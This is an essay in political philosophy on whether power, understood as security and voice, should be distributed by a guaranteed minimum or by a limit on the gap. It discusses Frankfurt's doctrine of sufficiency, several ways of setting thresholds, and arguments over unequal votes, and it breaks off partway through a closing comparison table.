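# Should Power Be Distributed by a Minimum for Everyone or by a Limit on the Gap?

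## What does it mean to have enough power rather than equal power?

Sufficientarianism is a family of views in political philosophy which hold that justice is mainly about everyone having enough, whereas egalitarianism holds that justice requires equal shares of some good such as money, opportunity or welfare. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave sufficientarianism its best-known defence in a 1987 essay about money, and other philosophers have since applied the idea to healthcare, education and the duties of one generation to the next.

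Power looks like a harder case. A person can have enough to eat regardless of what the neighbours eat, but it is much less obvious that a person can be safe enough, or have enough influence over a shared decision, regardless of what the neighbours can do. The practical choice is between a floor, which is a minimum amount of a good that everyone should have, and a gap limit, which restricts how much more of the good one party may have than another, as a ratio or as a difference. A gap limit differs from a cap, which is a maximum that nobody may exceed, whatever others have. If Frankfurt's argument about money also holds for power, then justice requires only a high enough floor, and the gap above it may grow without limit.

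### Frankfurt on money

Frankfurt's essay reappeared, slightly revised, as *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*, the first part of the book *On Inequality* (2015). Frankfurt argues that it is morally important for each person to have enough money, but that economic equality has no particular moral importance in itself. In his view, if everyone had enough, the remaining differences would be of no special moral concern.

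One argument for aiming at enough rather than equality is that a government could abolish income inequality by making everyone equally poor, and there is little to be said for doing so. Another argument uses an example of scarcity. Ten people each need at least five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. Eight people can live if the other two get nothing, but if all ten share equally, each gets four units and everyone dies. Frankfurt calls it "morally grotesque" to insist on equal shares in this case.

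Frankfurt then adds a forty-first unit. Giving it to one of the two people who have nothing would not save that person, who needs five. The case therefore counts against the principle that nobody should have more than enough while others have less than enough. Frankfurt allows that getting closer to a threshold is often worth something, but here only reaching it helps.

The medicine case refutes a rule of equal shares with no exceptions. It gives less support to the claim that gaps above the threshold are harmless, because the people who fare worst in it are dying for lack of medicine. Frankfurt supports that claim with two other arguments. First, most people feel no moral unease at the gap between the well-to-do and the extremely rich, so perhaps poverty troubles them because the poor have too little, rather than because they have less than others. Second, the money other people have has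 nothing directly to do with what a person needs for the life that suits them. Someone who keeps measuring their income against other people's loses sight of their own needs and ambitions.

In this doctrine, a person has enough money when they are content with having no more than they do, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. This is more than a bare minimum, because people living on the brink are not usually content. Someone who has enough may still welcome more. Other sufficientarians set the threshold by quite different standards.

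Five units of medicine keep a person alive no matter how many a neighbour takes. Armed guards are different if the households on a street distrust each other. Five guards may be plenty against neighbours with five, but useless against a neighbour with fifty, so the number a household needs depends directly on how many its neighbours have.

### What Frankfurt conceded

In his 1987 essay, Frankfurt accepted that economic inequality might produce undesirable differences in social status or political influence, and that this could be a convincing reason to recommend equality. His thesis permits this, because equality would then be valuable as a means to something else. He also admitted, less comfortably for his thesis, that large amounts of money can bring exceptional power or prestige, so a person who has to compete with others cannot sensibly work out how much is enough without considering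 how much those others are likely to have.

Frankfurt is blunter about politics in the opening pages he added for the 2015 book. He says that the rich may use their advantage to seek inappropriate influence over elections and regulation, and that legislation must protect those processes from distortion.

This appeal to legislation leaves the doctrine intact, provided that laws can stop wealth from turning into influence. Frankfurt does not say how much influence each citizen should have, or whether the shares should be equal. The remark about competition is a more serious problem for the doctrine, because in a competition how much is enough depends on how much other people have. Frankfurt could treat this as a complication for people in certain kinds of rivalry when the subject was money, but rivalry may well be the normal condition when the subject is power.

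Frankfurt accepts that everyone may be entitled to certain things as human beings, but he bases this entitlement on impartial respect for their common humanity, not on any value in equality. Weithman, in a review of *On Inequality*, replies that common citizenship in a liberal democracy could ground equal shares in the same way, if citizens needed equal shares to relate to one another as equals, which relational egalitarians treat as the main subject of justice. People could then have a right to the same as everyone else even if they should care only about having enough. One person, one vote is an obvious candidate for such a right.

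### The same amount, enough, or not too far behind

The word "enough" is ambiguous, and the political theorist Adrian Blau clarifies it by distinguishing three kinds of claim. Equality requires that everyone have the same amount of a good. Sufficiency, in Blau's strict sense, requires that everyone have at least some absolute amount, regardless of what others have. The third kind of claim is that everyone should have at least a relative amount, such as half the average.

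Suppose that at a public meeting about a building project, a teacher speaks for 10 minutes, a baker for 20 and a developer for 60. The meeting violates equality, which would have given each of them 30 minutes. It satisfies an absolute threshold of 10 minutes. It fails a relative threshold of half the average, or 15 minutes, because the teacher speaks for only 10.

If the developer speaks for 180 minutes and the others speak for as long as before, the average rises to 70 minutes and the relative threshold to 35. The baker then falls below the relative threshold along with the teacher, though neither has lost any time. Everyone still meets the absolute threshold. If everyone gets two minutes at a third meeting, equality and the relative threshold are both satisfied, but nobody has enough time to explain anything.

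Some relative thresholds are equivalent to limits on the gap. For example, requiring everyone's speaking time to be within 10 minutes of the longest speaker's limits the gap to 10 minutes. A threshold of half the average limits the gap less directly, since it allows a large gap as long as everyone has at least half the average.

Sufficientarians disagree among themselves about what follows once everyone has reached the threshold. As Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, recounts, philosophers since Paula Casal's 2007 article on the subject have usually built the view out of a positive thesis and one of two companions:

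- The positive thesis is that it is especially important to bring people up to the threshold. If the threshold is 10 minutes and someone has had three, that person's next seven minutes matter a great deal.
- The negative thesis is that inequalities above the threshold do not matter to justice. Once everyone has had 10 minutes, the developer may have 60 or 180.
- The shift thesis, which Liam Shields proposed as an alternative to the negative thesis, is that reasons to benefit people change in weight, without vanishing, once they have enough. There is still a reason to give the teacher an eleventh minute, but it is a reason of a different weight.

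On a rival view called prioritarianism, the importance of a benefit declines smoothly as its recipient becomes better off. Shields's thesis is that the rate of decline changes abruptly at the threshold. *Why not More Equality?*, a discussion of Shields's position, classes it as agnostic about inequalities above the threshold rather than indifferent to them.

The negative thesis matters most to the choice between a floor and a gap limit. The positive thesis supports a floor without ruling out a gap limit, so an egalitarian can accept it. Timmer goes further and argues that sufficientarianism requires only that benefits below the threshold take priority over benefits above it. Some other rule, perhaps even an egalitarian one, could then apply above the threshold. Only someone who accepts the negative thesis has to say that justice doesn't require a gap limit above the floor.

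### Power to do things and power over people

Power is harder to count than minutes, partly because the word has two meanings. "Power to" is an ability. Thomas Hobbes defined power in this sense as a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good. "Power over" is a relation between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives the political scientist Robert Dahl's formula for it: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

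In *Automatic Authorities*, a study of power exercised through AI, Lazar (2024) measures the power one party (A) has over another (B) along three dimensions. Degree is how much A can do to B, from choosing the advertisements B sees to deciding whether B lives or dies. Scope is how much of B's life A can affect. Concentration is how many people A has such power over.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to the idea of distributing power. In her view, power is a relation that exists only in action, not something people possess in larger or smaller amounts. A theorist who looks at how much power each person holds will therefore miss the institutions that put some people at the mercy of others. This is a good reason not to picture a minimum of power as a ration handed to each person. But we can still ask how well protected each person is within those relations, and how much each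 person's view counts.

The power at issue here consists of security and voice. Security is protection from what others can do to you, so it limits their power over you. Voice is influence on shared decisions. It begins as a power to do something, though a majority that wins a vote also gains some power over the minority. A person can have security without voice, or voice without security. A foreign resident in a country with honest courts may be quite secure but have no vote, while a citizen in a district run by gangs may vote in every election and be afraid to go out.

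Guaranteeing each person a minimum of power can also fail to limit power that someone spreads thinly over many people. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which A can nudge each voter towards A's views by a fraction of a per cent. A has very little power over any single voter but may still decide the election, and a rule that protected every individual from heavy pressure would not prevent this.

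AI affects both people's power to do things and their power over others. It lets people get more done, but unevenly, according to Lazar, because those with access to it generally already have advantages. Lazar also thinks language models could empower people who cannot afford professional expertise. But AI also gives governments and companies cheap ways to watch people, sort them and remove options from them. So a person could become able to do more while others' power over that person grew faster.

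### Why the step from money to power is difficult

A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. Harry Brighouse (2004), in *More on Positional Goods*, gives a definition of this kind from a paper he wrote with Adam Swift, and their main example is education. A bachelor's degree is less useful for getting a job when the other applicants are more qualified, even if the graduate knows as much as before. Education is only partly positional, since the pleasure of learning a subject does not depend on how much others know. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, lists political influence among the goods that philosophers often regard as positional.

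The teacher's 10 minutes at the public meeting were a ninth of what the audience heard when the developer spoke for 60 minutes, and a twenty-first when the developer spoke for 180. Ten minutes is still enough if the teacher only needs to set out an argument, but a fixed minimum number of minutes no longer secures a reasonable chance of affecting the decision. People can therefore stay above a minimum set for a positional good while losing what they wanted the good for.

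Several philosophers conclude that the dispute between sufficiency and equality partly disappears for goods whose value depends on one's relative position. Someone who cares only that everyone has enough may have to favour equal or nearly equal shares of these goods, because nothing else will give everyone enough. Cass calls this the convergence thesis and doubts that it holds as widely as its defenders suppose. The link between value and relative position is often contingent, and in those cases people can weaken it. For example, a law could make employers consider only the qualifications that a job requires, or economic growth could create more and better jobs for the less educated. Neither remedy works for goods that consist in a relative position, such as coming first in a race.

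Frankfurt's call for laws to protect elections from the rich would leave wealth unequal but cut its connection to influence. Security seems to allow a similar approach, at least sometimes. A court that enforces the law against strong and weak alike makes a neighbour's strength matter less without reducing it. Voice in a contested decision seems more competitive, since the decision can go only one way and whatever moves it towards one side moves it away from the other. It is not purely competitive, because people can want a hearing as well as a result, but the contrast gives some reason to expect that a guaranteed minimum of security will work differently from a guaranteed minimum of voice.

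Anyone who wants to extend Frankfurt's doctrine to power therefore has to say how much security or voice is enough, and whether that amount stays fixed when other people become far more capable. In the medicine example, five units were enough, and that amount did not depend on how capable other people were.

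## How do theories of sufficiency decide where the threshold lies?

Frankfurt's test for having enough money was contentment. Later sufficientarians have looked for firmer tests, though *Sufficiency and the Minimally Good Life* (2021) criticizes the shortage of well-developed accounts of the threshold. Most of the accounts concern a person's welfare or general opportunities, not power, but each implies something about how much security or voice a person needs.

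### Thresholds of welfare

The British philosopher Roger Crisp (2003) ties the threshold to compassion. He imagines an impartial spectator who puts herself in the place of everyone affected by a decision and feels compassion for those who are badly off. The threshold is the point at which a person's life is good enough that she no longer feels compassion for them. Crisp gives people below that point absolute priority, so any non-trivial benefit to them outweighs any benefit to people above it. Above that point, being worse off than someone else gives a person no special claim. In Crisp's example, someone in Beverly Hills can give fine wine either to 10 rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people. The rich are slightly worse off, but this seems to be no reason to favour them.

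The American philosopher Larry Temkin objected that compassion is a poor guide to justice, because people feel it even for those who deserve their suffering. Crisp replied that the spectator's compassion is a "theorized" kind that responds to just claims. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, finds this circular, because we would have to know which claims are just before we could tell where her compassion ends.

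The compassion test also works badly for power, because it depends on how well a person's life is going. A prosperous immigrant who cannot vote may have a very good life, and so may a family that lives comfortably beside a warlord who happens to leave it alone. The spectator would feel little compassion for either. She would notice a lack of voice or security only once it had made somebody's life go badly.

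The political theorist Robert Huseby sets two thresholds, a lower one at basic needs and an upper one at contentment. As Knight (2021) notes in *Enough is too much*, Huseby gives everyone below the upper threshold absolute priority over everyone above it. Huseby also thinks it is harder to be content when many others are much better off, so a person may need more to reach the upper threshold in an unequal society.

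The lower threshold plausibly includes physical safety, but contentment is an unreliable measure of power. If people have enough power when they are content, then the subjects of a popular dictator may have enough voice, because people can get used to having no say. An anxious billionaire with a private army may never have enough security. We could follow Frankfurt and ask when it is reasonable to be content, but then we would need to know how much power a person can reasonably expect, which is what we were trying to determine.

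Benbaji proposes several thresholds, each at a point where a small loss of well-being changes the kind of life a person has. The lowest is personhood. Suppose that anyone who falls below −30 on a scale of well-being loses the mental capacities that make them a person. We can either keep X, who is just above this line, from falling to −31, or use the same resources to raise Y from −25 to −20. Y would gain more, but Benbaji expects most of us to help X. If X's personhood were safe, this special reason to help X would disappear, even if the gap between X and Y stayed the same.

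Another threshold separates pain from its absence, and Benbaji links it to the poverty line. The highest is luxury, above which a small benefit just means another holiday or a better wine. The more thresholds people have yet to reach, the more it matters to benefit them. Differences in well-being have no moral significance between one threshold and the next.

Power seems to have some breaks of this kind. Getting a first vote changes a person's standing more than getting a few extra minutes to speak, and a household either can or can't keep attackers out until help arrives. Benbaji's thresholds mark people's conditions, such as being in pain, rather than amounts of a resource. Being safe from attack is also a condition. What counts as safe stays the same when a neighbour hires more guards, but a household may then need more guards of its own to be safe.

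Timmer identifies three claims that all such thresholds share. The priority claim is that we have non-instrumental reasons to put benefits in some ranges ahead of benefits in others. The continuum claim is that at least two of these ranges lie on the same scale, so the same good is at stake above and below the threshold. The deficiency claim is that benefits in the lower range take priority. John Rawls's ranking of basic liberties ahead of income satisfies the priority claim but not the continuum claim, because liberties and income are different goods.

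To apply the continuum claim to power, we have to decide how many scales to use. On a single scale from powerless to powerful, great influence could offset a lack of protection. Separate scales for security and voice would each need their own threshold.

### Freedom from duress

David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen defend separate scales in *Freedom from Duress* (2015). They define duress as significant pressure against succeeding in a central area of life, of a kind that would impede any normal human being in a similar situation. People have enough when they are free from such pressure in every central area. This standard demands more than meeting basic needs, which they think frees people only to survive. It also concerns opportunities rather than results, so someone who ignores good opportunities is not under duress.

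Axelsen and Nielsen's theory limits justice to the areas of life that matter to every human being, whatever else they want. They mention health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedoms, but do not insist on an exact list. The theory could use a cross-cultural list like Martha Nussbaum's, or citizens could work one out through public deliberation.

To defend this restriction, Axelsen and Nielsen compare two imaginary societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough freedom in the central areas. In Squandaria, some people cannot live healthily, some have never learned to think critically, and others are treated disrespectfully, but the citizens make up the lost welfare by counting leaves of grass, for which they have superb facilities. If contentment were all that mattered, the two societies would be equally good. Axelsen and Nielsen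 think Succeedia is clearly better, and that Squandaria's citizens could demand policies that would make their society more like it.

The comparison is effective against contentment theories, but it relies on a pastime that hardly anyone values. A Squandaria whose citizens had given up some political freedom for wonderful music or an intense religious life would be harder to judge. Axelsen and Nielsen have a better argument that doesn't depend on the example. They argue that when I make a claim on other people, they must be able to accept my grounds as relevant. Even people who care little about politics can see why someone would demand political freedom, but nobody owes a stranger better opportunities for counting grass or hot-air ballooning. Claims to security and voice both meet this requirement.

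Each central area has its own threshold, and a surplus in one area cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Someone with wonderful friendships but hardly any education is still under duress. Axelsen and Nielsen use this idea to answer Temkin's example of an employer who rejects a job applicant because of race or religion. The applicant has plenty and will have a fulfilling life anyway, so sufficientarians seem unable to object. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that discrimination puts the applicant's social status and self-respect under heavy pressure, so the applicant does not have enough in that area, however much money they have.

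By the same reasoning, wealth cannot make up for a shortfall of power. If a government denied a minority the vote and paid its members generously each year in return, they would still be under duress. So would a rich merchant whom the police could beat with impunity. On this theory, money can still help when it buys the missing good itself. For example, the merchant would be more secure if he hired bodyguards who could keep the police away.

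Ruling out trade-offs makes it harder to set priorities. Suppose a poor country can afford either safer streets in one district or polling stations in another. The theory gives no way to tell which residents are worse off, although, as Timmer points out about Nussbaum's similar view, it can still give each group priority over people who already have enough of the good in question. Axelsen and Nielsen accept that the choice between the two groups is tragic, because whichever group loses out remains under duress, and they argue that a single scale would only hide this. They may be right, but their argument doesn't help the official decide how to spend the money.

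How much is enough varies from one area to another. For health, housing, nutrition and security, Axelsen and Nielsen think a decent absolute level is enough, and it does not matter if others have more. Political influence, social status and the social bases of self-respect are strongly positional, so other people's larger shares can themselves put a person under pressure, as when one class of citizens has an extra vote. In these areas nobody has enough unless shares are equal or nearly equal. For goods with both positional and non-positional aspects, they recommend avoiding great inequalities.

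So voice requires near-equality, while security requires only a decent minimum. The claim about security is less convincing. Security resembles housing and nutrition when the danger is a flood or an infectious disease, but on the street of distrustful households with armed guards, it is a positional good by Axelsen and Nielsen's own reasoning.

### Objections to thresholds

Critics often complain that any threshold is arbitrary. The philosopher Richard Arneson points out that the ability to run one's own life comes in degrees, and he sees no level at which a person suddenly has enough of it. Paula Casal finds it strange that someone could drop from absolute priority to none just by crossing a line.

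Benbaji replies that well-being only seems continuous because philosophers describe it with numbers. Losing one's personhood may be a drop of a single unit, but it is not a small change. This is persuasive about personhood and perhaps about pain, but less so about luxury. Timmer replies that any view with a priority rule, including Rawls's, involves sudden shifts, and that a threshold can have a place in a theory of justice without matching a natural break in the world. Huseby (2017) finds some plausibility in Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts. If that is right, Shields's theory, which has a single shift, would be a minimal form of prioritarianism.

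A minimum of voice probably has to be set by agreement, as Timmer's reply allows. Voice has one obvious natural threshold, the point at which a person or group can decide the outcome, but it cannot serve as a minimum for all because not everyone can be above it in a contested decision.

Casal also accuses sufficientarians of indifference to unfairness above the threshold. Imagine a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It receives a huge donation, which pays for delicious meals and the best films. The administrators arbitrarily give these luxuries to only a few patients. That seems unfair, even though every patient has enough.

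Axelsen and Nielsen reply that many of the inequalities that trouble us above the threshold in fact leave someone below it. The very rich can usually buy political influence and status, so their wealth may put poorer people under duress. If it didn't, Axelsen and Nielsen wouldn't object to the rich having yachts and mansions while everyone else had decent apartments and a reasonable standing in society. This is a good answer about billionaires, but it doesn't help with the hospital patients, because a lack of better films hardly puts them under duress.

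Shields avoids the objection by not claiming that inequalities above the threshold are harmless. Pierre-Étienne Vandamme points out in *Why not More Equality?* that Shields's theory of justice is therefore incomplete and needs another principle, possibly an egalitarian one, for people who have enough. *Sufficientarianism*, an overview of the debate, also argues that sufficiency is more plausible when it allows for concerns about equality.

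Vandamme sees practical reasons for concentrating on the minimum, since deprivation is urgent and voters may accept a minimum more readily than equality. But these reasons do not show that the remaining inequalities are just. Vandamme also suspects that some well-off people like sufficientarianism because it lets them keep their surplus. The same suspicion is reasonable about power, because the people who decide how much of it everyone needs often have the most.

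Whereas Casal thinks that sufficientarians ask for too little, Knight thinks that they ask for too much. Knight's excessiveness objection applies even to sufficientarians who care about equality above the threshold, as long as they give absolute priority to bringing people up to it. Knight sets the threshold at 100 units of whatever good is at stake, and compares four pairs of outcomes:

| What absolute priority overrides | Outcome Knight prefers | Outcome absolute priority requires |
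|---|---|---|
| The size of the benefits | One person has 200, another has 99 | Both have 100 |
| The number of people who benefit | Ten people have 200 each, one has 99 | All eleven have 100 |
| What people deserve | Saints have 200, sinners have 99 | Saints have 100, sinners have 200 |
| Fairness above the threshold | Three people have 200, 200 and 99 | They have 300, 100 and 100 |

The saints deserve 200 units because they work tirelessly at useful jobs, and the sinners, who waste their talents, deserve 90. In the last pair, one person gains a single unit, but another loses 100 and a third, who already had plenty, gains 100.

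The last pair is the most worrying for power. Suppose a city can make its last unsafe district just safe enough only by making one militia far stronger than all the others. If everyone else stayed above the threshold, absolute priority would require the city to do this. Axelsen and Nielsen could reply that nobody is safe with such a militia around, so the city would not have given everyone enough. But, as Knight notes, such a reply fully answers the objection only if every inequality above the threshold also leaves someone below it, which Axelsen and Nielsen do not claim.

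Absolute priority is also very expensive when it covers safety. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) distinguishes insufficiency caused by low income from insufficiency caused by threats to health and safety. It argues that isolated examples have misled Crisp and Benbaji, because trivial burdens and benefits add up to significant ones. A rich country could give everyone an adequate income and still have money left, but it could always spend more to make accidents and assaults a little rarer.

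Knight imagines an airport that can either overhaul a shabby terminal, with no risk of serious injury, or build a new one. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries. Knight thinks it would be permissible to build the new terminal. If that is right, a minimum of security cannot mean preventing every serious injury regardless of what others would have to give up.

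Knight suggests that sufficientarians give benefits below the threshold extra weight instead of absolute priority. Suppose each unit above the threshold counts for 1 and each unit below it for 101. In the first pair, the outcome with 200 and 99 scores 100 × 1 + 199 × 101 = 20,199, and the outcome in which both people have 100 scores 200 × 101 = 20,200. One person therefore still has to give up 100 units so that the other can gain one. Any weight below 100 reverses the result, but sufficientarians would have to explain why they chose that weight, which is the arbitrariness problem again.

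In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall asks what value a threshold expresses. Suppose a life is good enough at 20 units. Agnes has an illness that has left her at either 0 or 11, with equal probability, and she must choose a treatment before she finds out which. One treatment adds 10 units only if she is at 0, so she will end up at 10 or 11. The other adds 10 only if she is at 11, so she will end up at 0 or 21. Her expected level is 10.5 with either treatment.

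Anyone who thinks it especially important to lift people over the threshold has to recommend the second treatment, even though it is no better for Agnes and nobody else is involved. Segall argues that sufficientarians must therefore appeal to an impersonal value, one that can make an outcome better without making it better for anyone. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, but Segall finds no such value for sufficientarians to appeal to.

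Segall's argument is about how good outcomes are, so it does not directly affect theories about what people owe one another. Axelsen and Nielsen's theory is one of these, and a minimum of security or voice is probably also best understood as something people owe one another. But if they owe it because citizens are entitled to equal standing, then the minimum rests on equality, which may require more than a minimum.

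### Can the threshold move?

Axelsen and Nielsen admit that their theory may look like "an egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing", since it calls for nearly equal shares in some areas. Arguably, it is one. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, describes Frankfurt's "enough" as a non-comparative standard. If we must know what other people have before we can say what someone needs, our standard is comparative. And a rule that everyone must have nearly the same influence limits the gap, even if its supporters call it sufficientarian.

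Axelsen and Nielsen object to a gap only if it leaves someone under duress. Their threshold, freedom from significant pressure, stays fixed, but how much of a good people need to reach it can change. Knight likewise says that this kind of aversion to inequality depends on the facts. If a more unequal distribution would do better at giving people enough, a sufficientarian has no reason to resist it, but an egalitarian still does.

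Suppose a reliable court and police force made a neighbour's fifty guards harmless. Axelsen and Nielsen would then stop worrying about the gap, but someone who thought the gap unjust in itself would not. Because the two views differ here, a theory can let the required number of guards rise and fall and still be sufficientarian.

The distinction is less helpful to someone who has to write a rule. A constitution cannot distribute freedom from duress directly, so it has to allocate things like votes, broadcasting time and police officers, and somebody has to decide how much of each to provide. If the law cannot stop one side's extra resources from weakening the other, the minimum has to rise whenever the stronger side gains, and it works much like a limit on the gap. Axelsen and Nielsen say that in positional areas others must not be "significantly better off", but they do not say how much more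 influence some citizens can have before the rest no longer have enough.

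## Can everyone have enough of a say when some have a larger say?

Political equality is the view that everyone should have an equal say in political matters. Political sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough of a say. Most democratic theorists defend political equality, but Blau suspects that some of their arguments support only political sufficiency, because their examples are about people who have no say at all.

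### Being heard less and not being heard

Blau mainly argues against the American philosopher Thomas Christiano. Christiano argues that people whom a society excludes from debate can see that it doesn't take their interests seriously, and can infer that it ranks them below others. He concludes that justice demands equal respect for everyone's judgment. But these excluded people not only have less of a say than others, they have no say at all. If their treatment outrages us because they have no say, the argument shows only that everyone should have enough of a say.

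Blau thinks a stronger premise would repair some of Christiano's arguments. People who get a hearing, but whose views count for less, can also infer that others take them less seriously. Other arguments are harder to repair. Christiano writes that people who never take someone's judgment seriously in effect treat that person like a child or a madman. Blau doubts that this is true of people whom others hear and sometimes take seriously, though less often than they should. Most citizens of today's democracies are probably in this position.

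Christiano also argues that political inequality damages self-respect. Blau answers that first-past-the-post elections violate some principles of political equality, yet he and other theorists who criticize these elections have not suffered any deep loss of self-respect. This is weak evidence, since professors have many other reasons to respect themselves. Also, unlike a law giving some people extra votes, first-past-the-post doesn't single out a class of citizens as inferior.

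According to Blau, the American philosopher David Estlund makes the reverse mistake in attacking political equality. Estlund imagines a debate in which either one side gets 50 minutes and the other 60, or each gets two. He argues that the unequal debate is better, so equality cannot be all that matters. Blau agrees, but points out that nobody can explain a complex issue in two minutes. Blau thinks most theorists would prefer 40 minutes each to 50 and 60. He advises egalitarians to specify a minimum below which they would not equalize.

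Blau also gives an example of people who have some influence but less than they should. The owners of a new quarry want their lorries to run day and night. After a fair consultation with the nearby villagers, politicians allow lorries from 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays, or 40 hours a week. In a corrupt version, the owners bribe the politicians, who allow lorries from 6 am to 8 pm six days a week, or 84 hours. The villagers have still made a difference, since the owners wanted 168 hours. A sufficientarian can say the villagers did not have enough influence, but only if having enough means more than making some difference.

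### Two votes for the aristocrats

Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a law that gives the aristocracy a second vote while the plebs keep one vote each. They argue that the law makes the plebs worse off in absolute terms, because it reduces their share in collective decisions and officially labels them inferior decision-makers, which lowers their status and self-respect. The plebs no longer have enough, so a sufficientarian can object to the law without objecting to inequality as such.

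Blau replies that unequal votes can have this effect but do not always have it. For example, there may be so few aristocrats that they remain a permanent minority. We can test this reply on three imaginary towns, each with 100 voters, in which each class votes as a bloc:

| Plebs | Aristocrats | Result with one vote each | Result if aristocrats have two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | Plebs win 60 to 40 | Aristocrats win 80 to 60 |
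| 67 | 33 | Plebs win 67 to 33 | Plebs win 67 to 66 |
| 90 | 10 | Plebs win 90 to 10 | Plebs win 90 to 20 |

The second vote makes the aristocrats winners only if they are more than a third of the town but not a majority. In the town with 40 aristocrats, the plebs are a majority but never win, so Axelsen and Nielsen seem right that the plebs don't have enough influence. In the town with 10 aristocrats, the plebs get everything they vote for, as Blau's reply suggests.

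But Blau's reply depends on the plebs voting together. Suppose the 90 plebs split 52 to 38 over a new road, and the 10 aristocrats side with the 38. With one vote each, the 52 would beat the 48. If each aristocrat has two votes, the 48 have 58 votes and win. A small privileged class can therefore overrule a majority whenever the other citizens are split closely enough, which must happen quite often in a real town.

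If the plebs really did always agree, they would lose no decisions to the aristocrats' extra votes. Axelsen and Nielsen could still object to the law, since they think there is something inherently demeaning about it. They may be right, but this is a complaint about status, and the law seems insulting because it ranks some citizens above others.

Equal votes do not guarantee everyone enough influence either. With one vote each, the 10 aristocrats lose every decision by 90 to 10. This may not trouble us much, but it would if they were a religious minority. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes between giving a minority seats in proportion to its numbers and giving it enough seats to express its views effectively. Blau notes that enough seats could be fewer or more than political equality requires.

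### The cake and the vote

Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, go further than Axelsen and Nielsen by arguing that an unequal say necessarily leaves someone without enough of a say. If this is right, sufficientarians can defend "one person, one vote" without valuing equality for its own sake.

Bengtson and Nielsen begin with historical injustices, such as denying the vote to women or Black people. We can tell that these people had too little say without knowing exactly how much is enough. "One person, one vote" is harder for a sufficientarian to justify, because people with unequal votes might all have enough. Bengtson and Nielsen answer that political influence is a positional good. Having one vote makes you a dictator if nobody else has any, but puts you at the bottom of society if everyone else has two.

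In *Priority and Position*, Freiman (2014) points out that doubling everyone's votes gives no more power to people with fewer votes. Plebs who lost a vote by 80 to 60 would then lose by 160 to 120. Freiman treats political power as a fixed sum, so one person can gain it only if someone else loses it.

Bengtson and Nielsen then use a cake to distinguish two ways a good can be positional. Two self-interested people, A and B, have to divide it. If A takes more than half, B gets less than half, but only because the cake is limited. This positionality is extrinsic, and B may still have enough if the cake is large.

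A and B's say over how to divide the cake is intrinsically positional. If A has more than half the votes, A decides alone, whether B has 49% or 1%. A larger cake would not give B any more say. In this respect, a say resembles what Cass calls position-defined goods, such as coming first in a race.

The example is convincing for two people who disagree, but it is less clear what it shows about larger groups. Suppose three people have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes. Any two of them make a majority, so all three have equal power to decide the outcome despite their very unequal shares. If the shares were 51%, 47% and 2%, the first person would decide everything. A small change in vote shares can therefore greatly change how much influence each person has.

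Something similar happens in parliaments. A government in Israel needs 61 of the Knesset's 120 seats. Ellenberg notes in *Why winning seats may not make a new party politically decisive* that a new party with five seats has not necessarily brought its bloc five seats closer to governing, because it may have taken some of those seats from its allies.

*Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018) distinguishes ordinal positional goods, for which only rank matters, from cardinal ones, for which the size of the gap matters too. B's share of the vote is an ordinal good. Limiting A to twice as many votes as B would not help B, because A could still decide everything. In a large electorate with shifting alliances, the size of the gap matters more, so a limit on it could protect people even if it stopped short of equality.

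The cake example shows that when one person or bloc holds a secure majority, everyone else has too little influence, but not that every inequality in votes has this effect.

### One extra vote among five million

Bengtson and Nielsen consider a country with five million voters, in which everyone has one vote except Little, who has two. Little is the only member of a persistent minority. It is hard to believe that Little's second vote leaves the other citizens without enough of a say. But Little is still always outvoted, so perhaps Little is the one without enough influence. To avoid this complication, Bengtson and Nielsen give the extra vote to Random, an ordinary citizen, and call the case Random Democracy.

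They claim only that if Random Democracy violates political equality, it also violates political sufficiency, so egalitarians have no advantage in defending "one person, one vote". They do not insist that Random's second vote leaves anyone else with too little say.

Bengtson and Nielsen support this by looking at the reasons people give for wanting an equal say. One is that citizens need a vote to protect their interests. In an election with five million voters, one extra vote may be too small to give Random a relevantly better opportunity to do this. If so, they say, political equality is intact. If the extra vote does make a relevant difference, the other voters' opportunities are no longer equal, and because influence is positional, they are no longer sufficient either. They argue that the same reasoning applies if the point of voting is to govern oneself or to relate to other citizens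 as equals.

The weak step in the argument is the inference from an unequal say to an insufficient one. Before Random gets a second vote, each citizen has one vote out of 5,000,000. Afterwards, everyone except Random has one out of 5,000,001. Everyone would also have one out of 5,000,001 if an immigrant became a citizen and received a vote, and nobody thinks that a single new citizen deprives the rest of a sufficient say. So if Random's second vote wrongs the others, it seems to do so because Random has two votes and they each have one. It can hardly be because of how much influence they have lost.

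Egalitarians can also question whether the extra vote must affect elections to violate political equality. If equal votes express the equal standing of citizens, giving Random a second vote is a violation, though only a small one. Cass observes that some inequality in education or wealth seems unobjectionable, but any inequality in votes seems to be a reason for concern.

Bengtson and Nielsen could reply that the other voters lose status. They argue that giving some people two votes conveys that the rest are lesser citizens, and that a sufficientarian about influence can also be one about status. This loss of status would explain why Random's second vote is worse than a new citizen's first. But if nobody has enough status unless all citizens have the same status, the explanation is very close to the egalitarian one.

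### Would it be just as good if nobody had a vote?

Bengtson and Nielsen also give reasons to prefer political sufficiency. They rely on comparisons between five cases:

| Case | Who has how many votes | Who has too little of a say, according to Bengtson and Nielsen |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody has a vote | Everyone |
| All | Everyone has one | Nobody |
| Random+ | Everyone has one, except Random, who has two | Perhaps nobody |
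| Random– | Everyone has two, except Random, who has one | Random, much more clearly |
| Dictator | Nobody has a vote, except Dictator, who has one | Everyone except Dictator |

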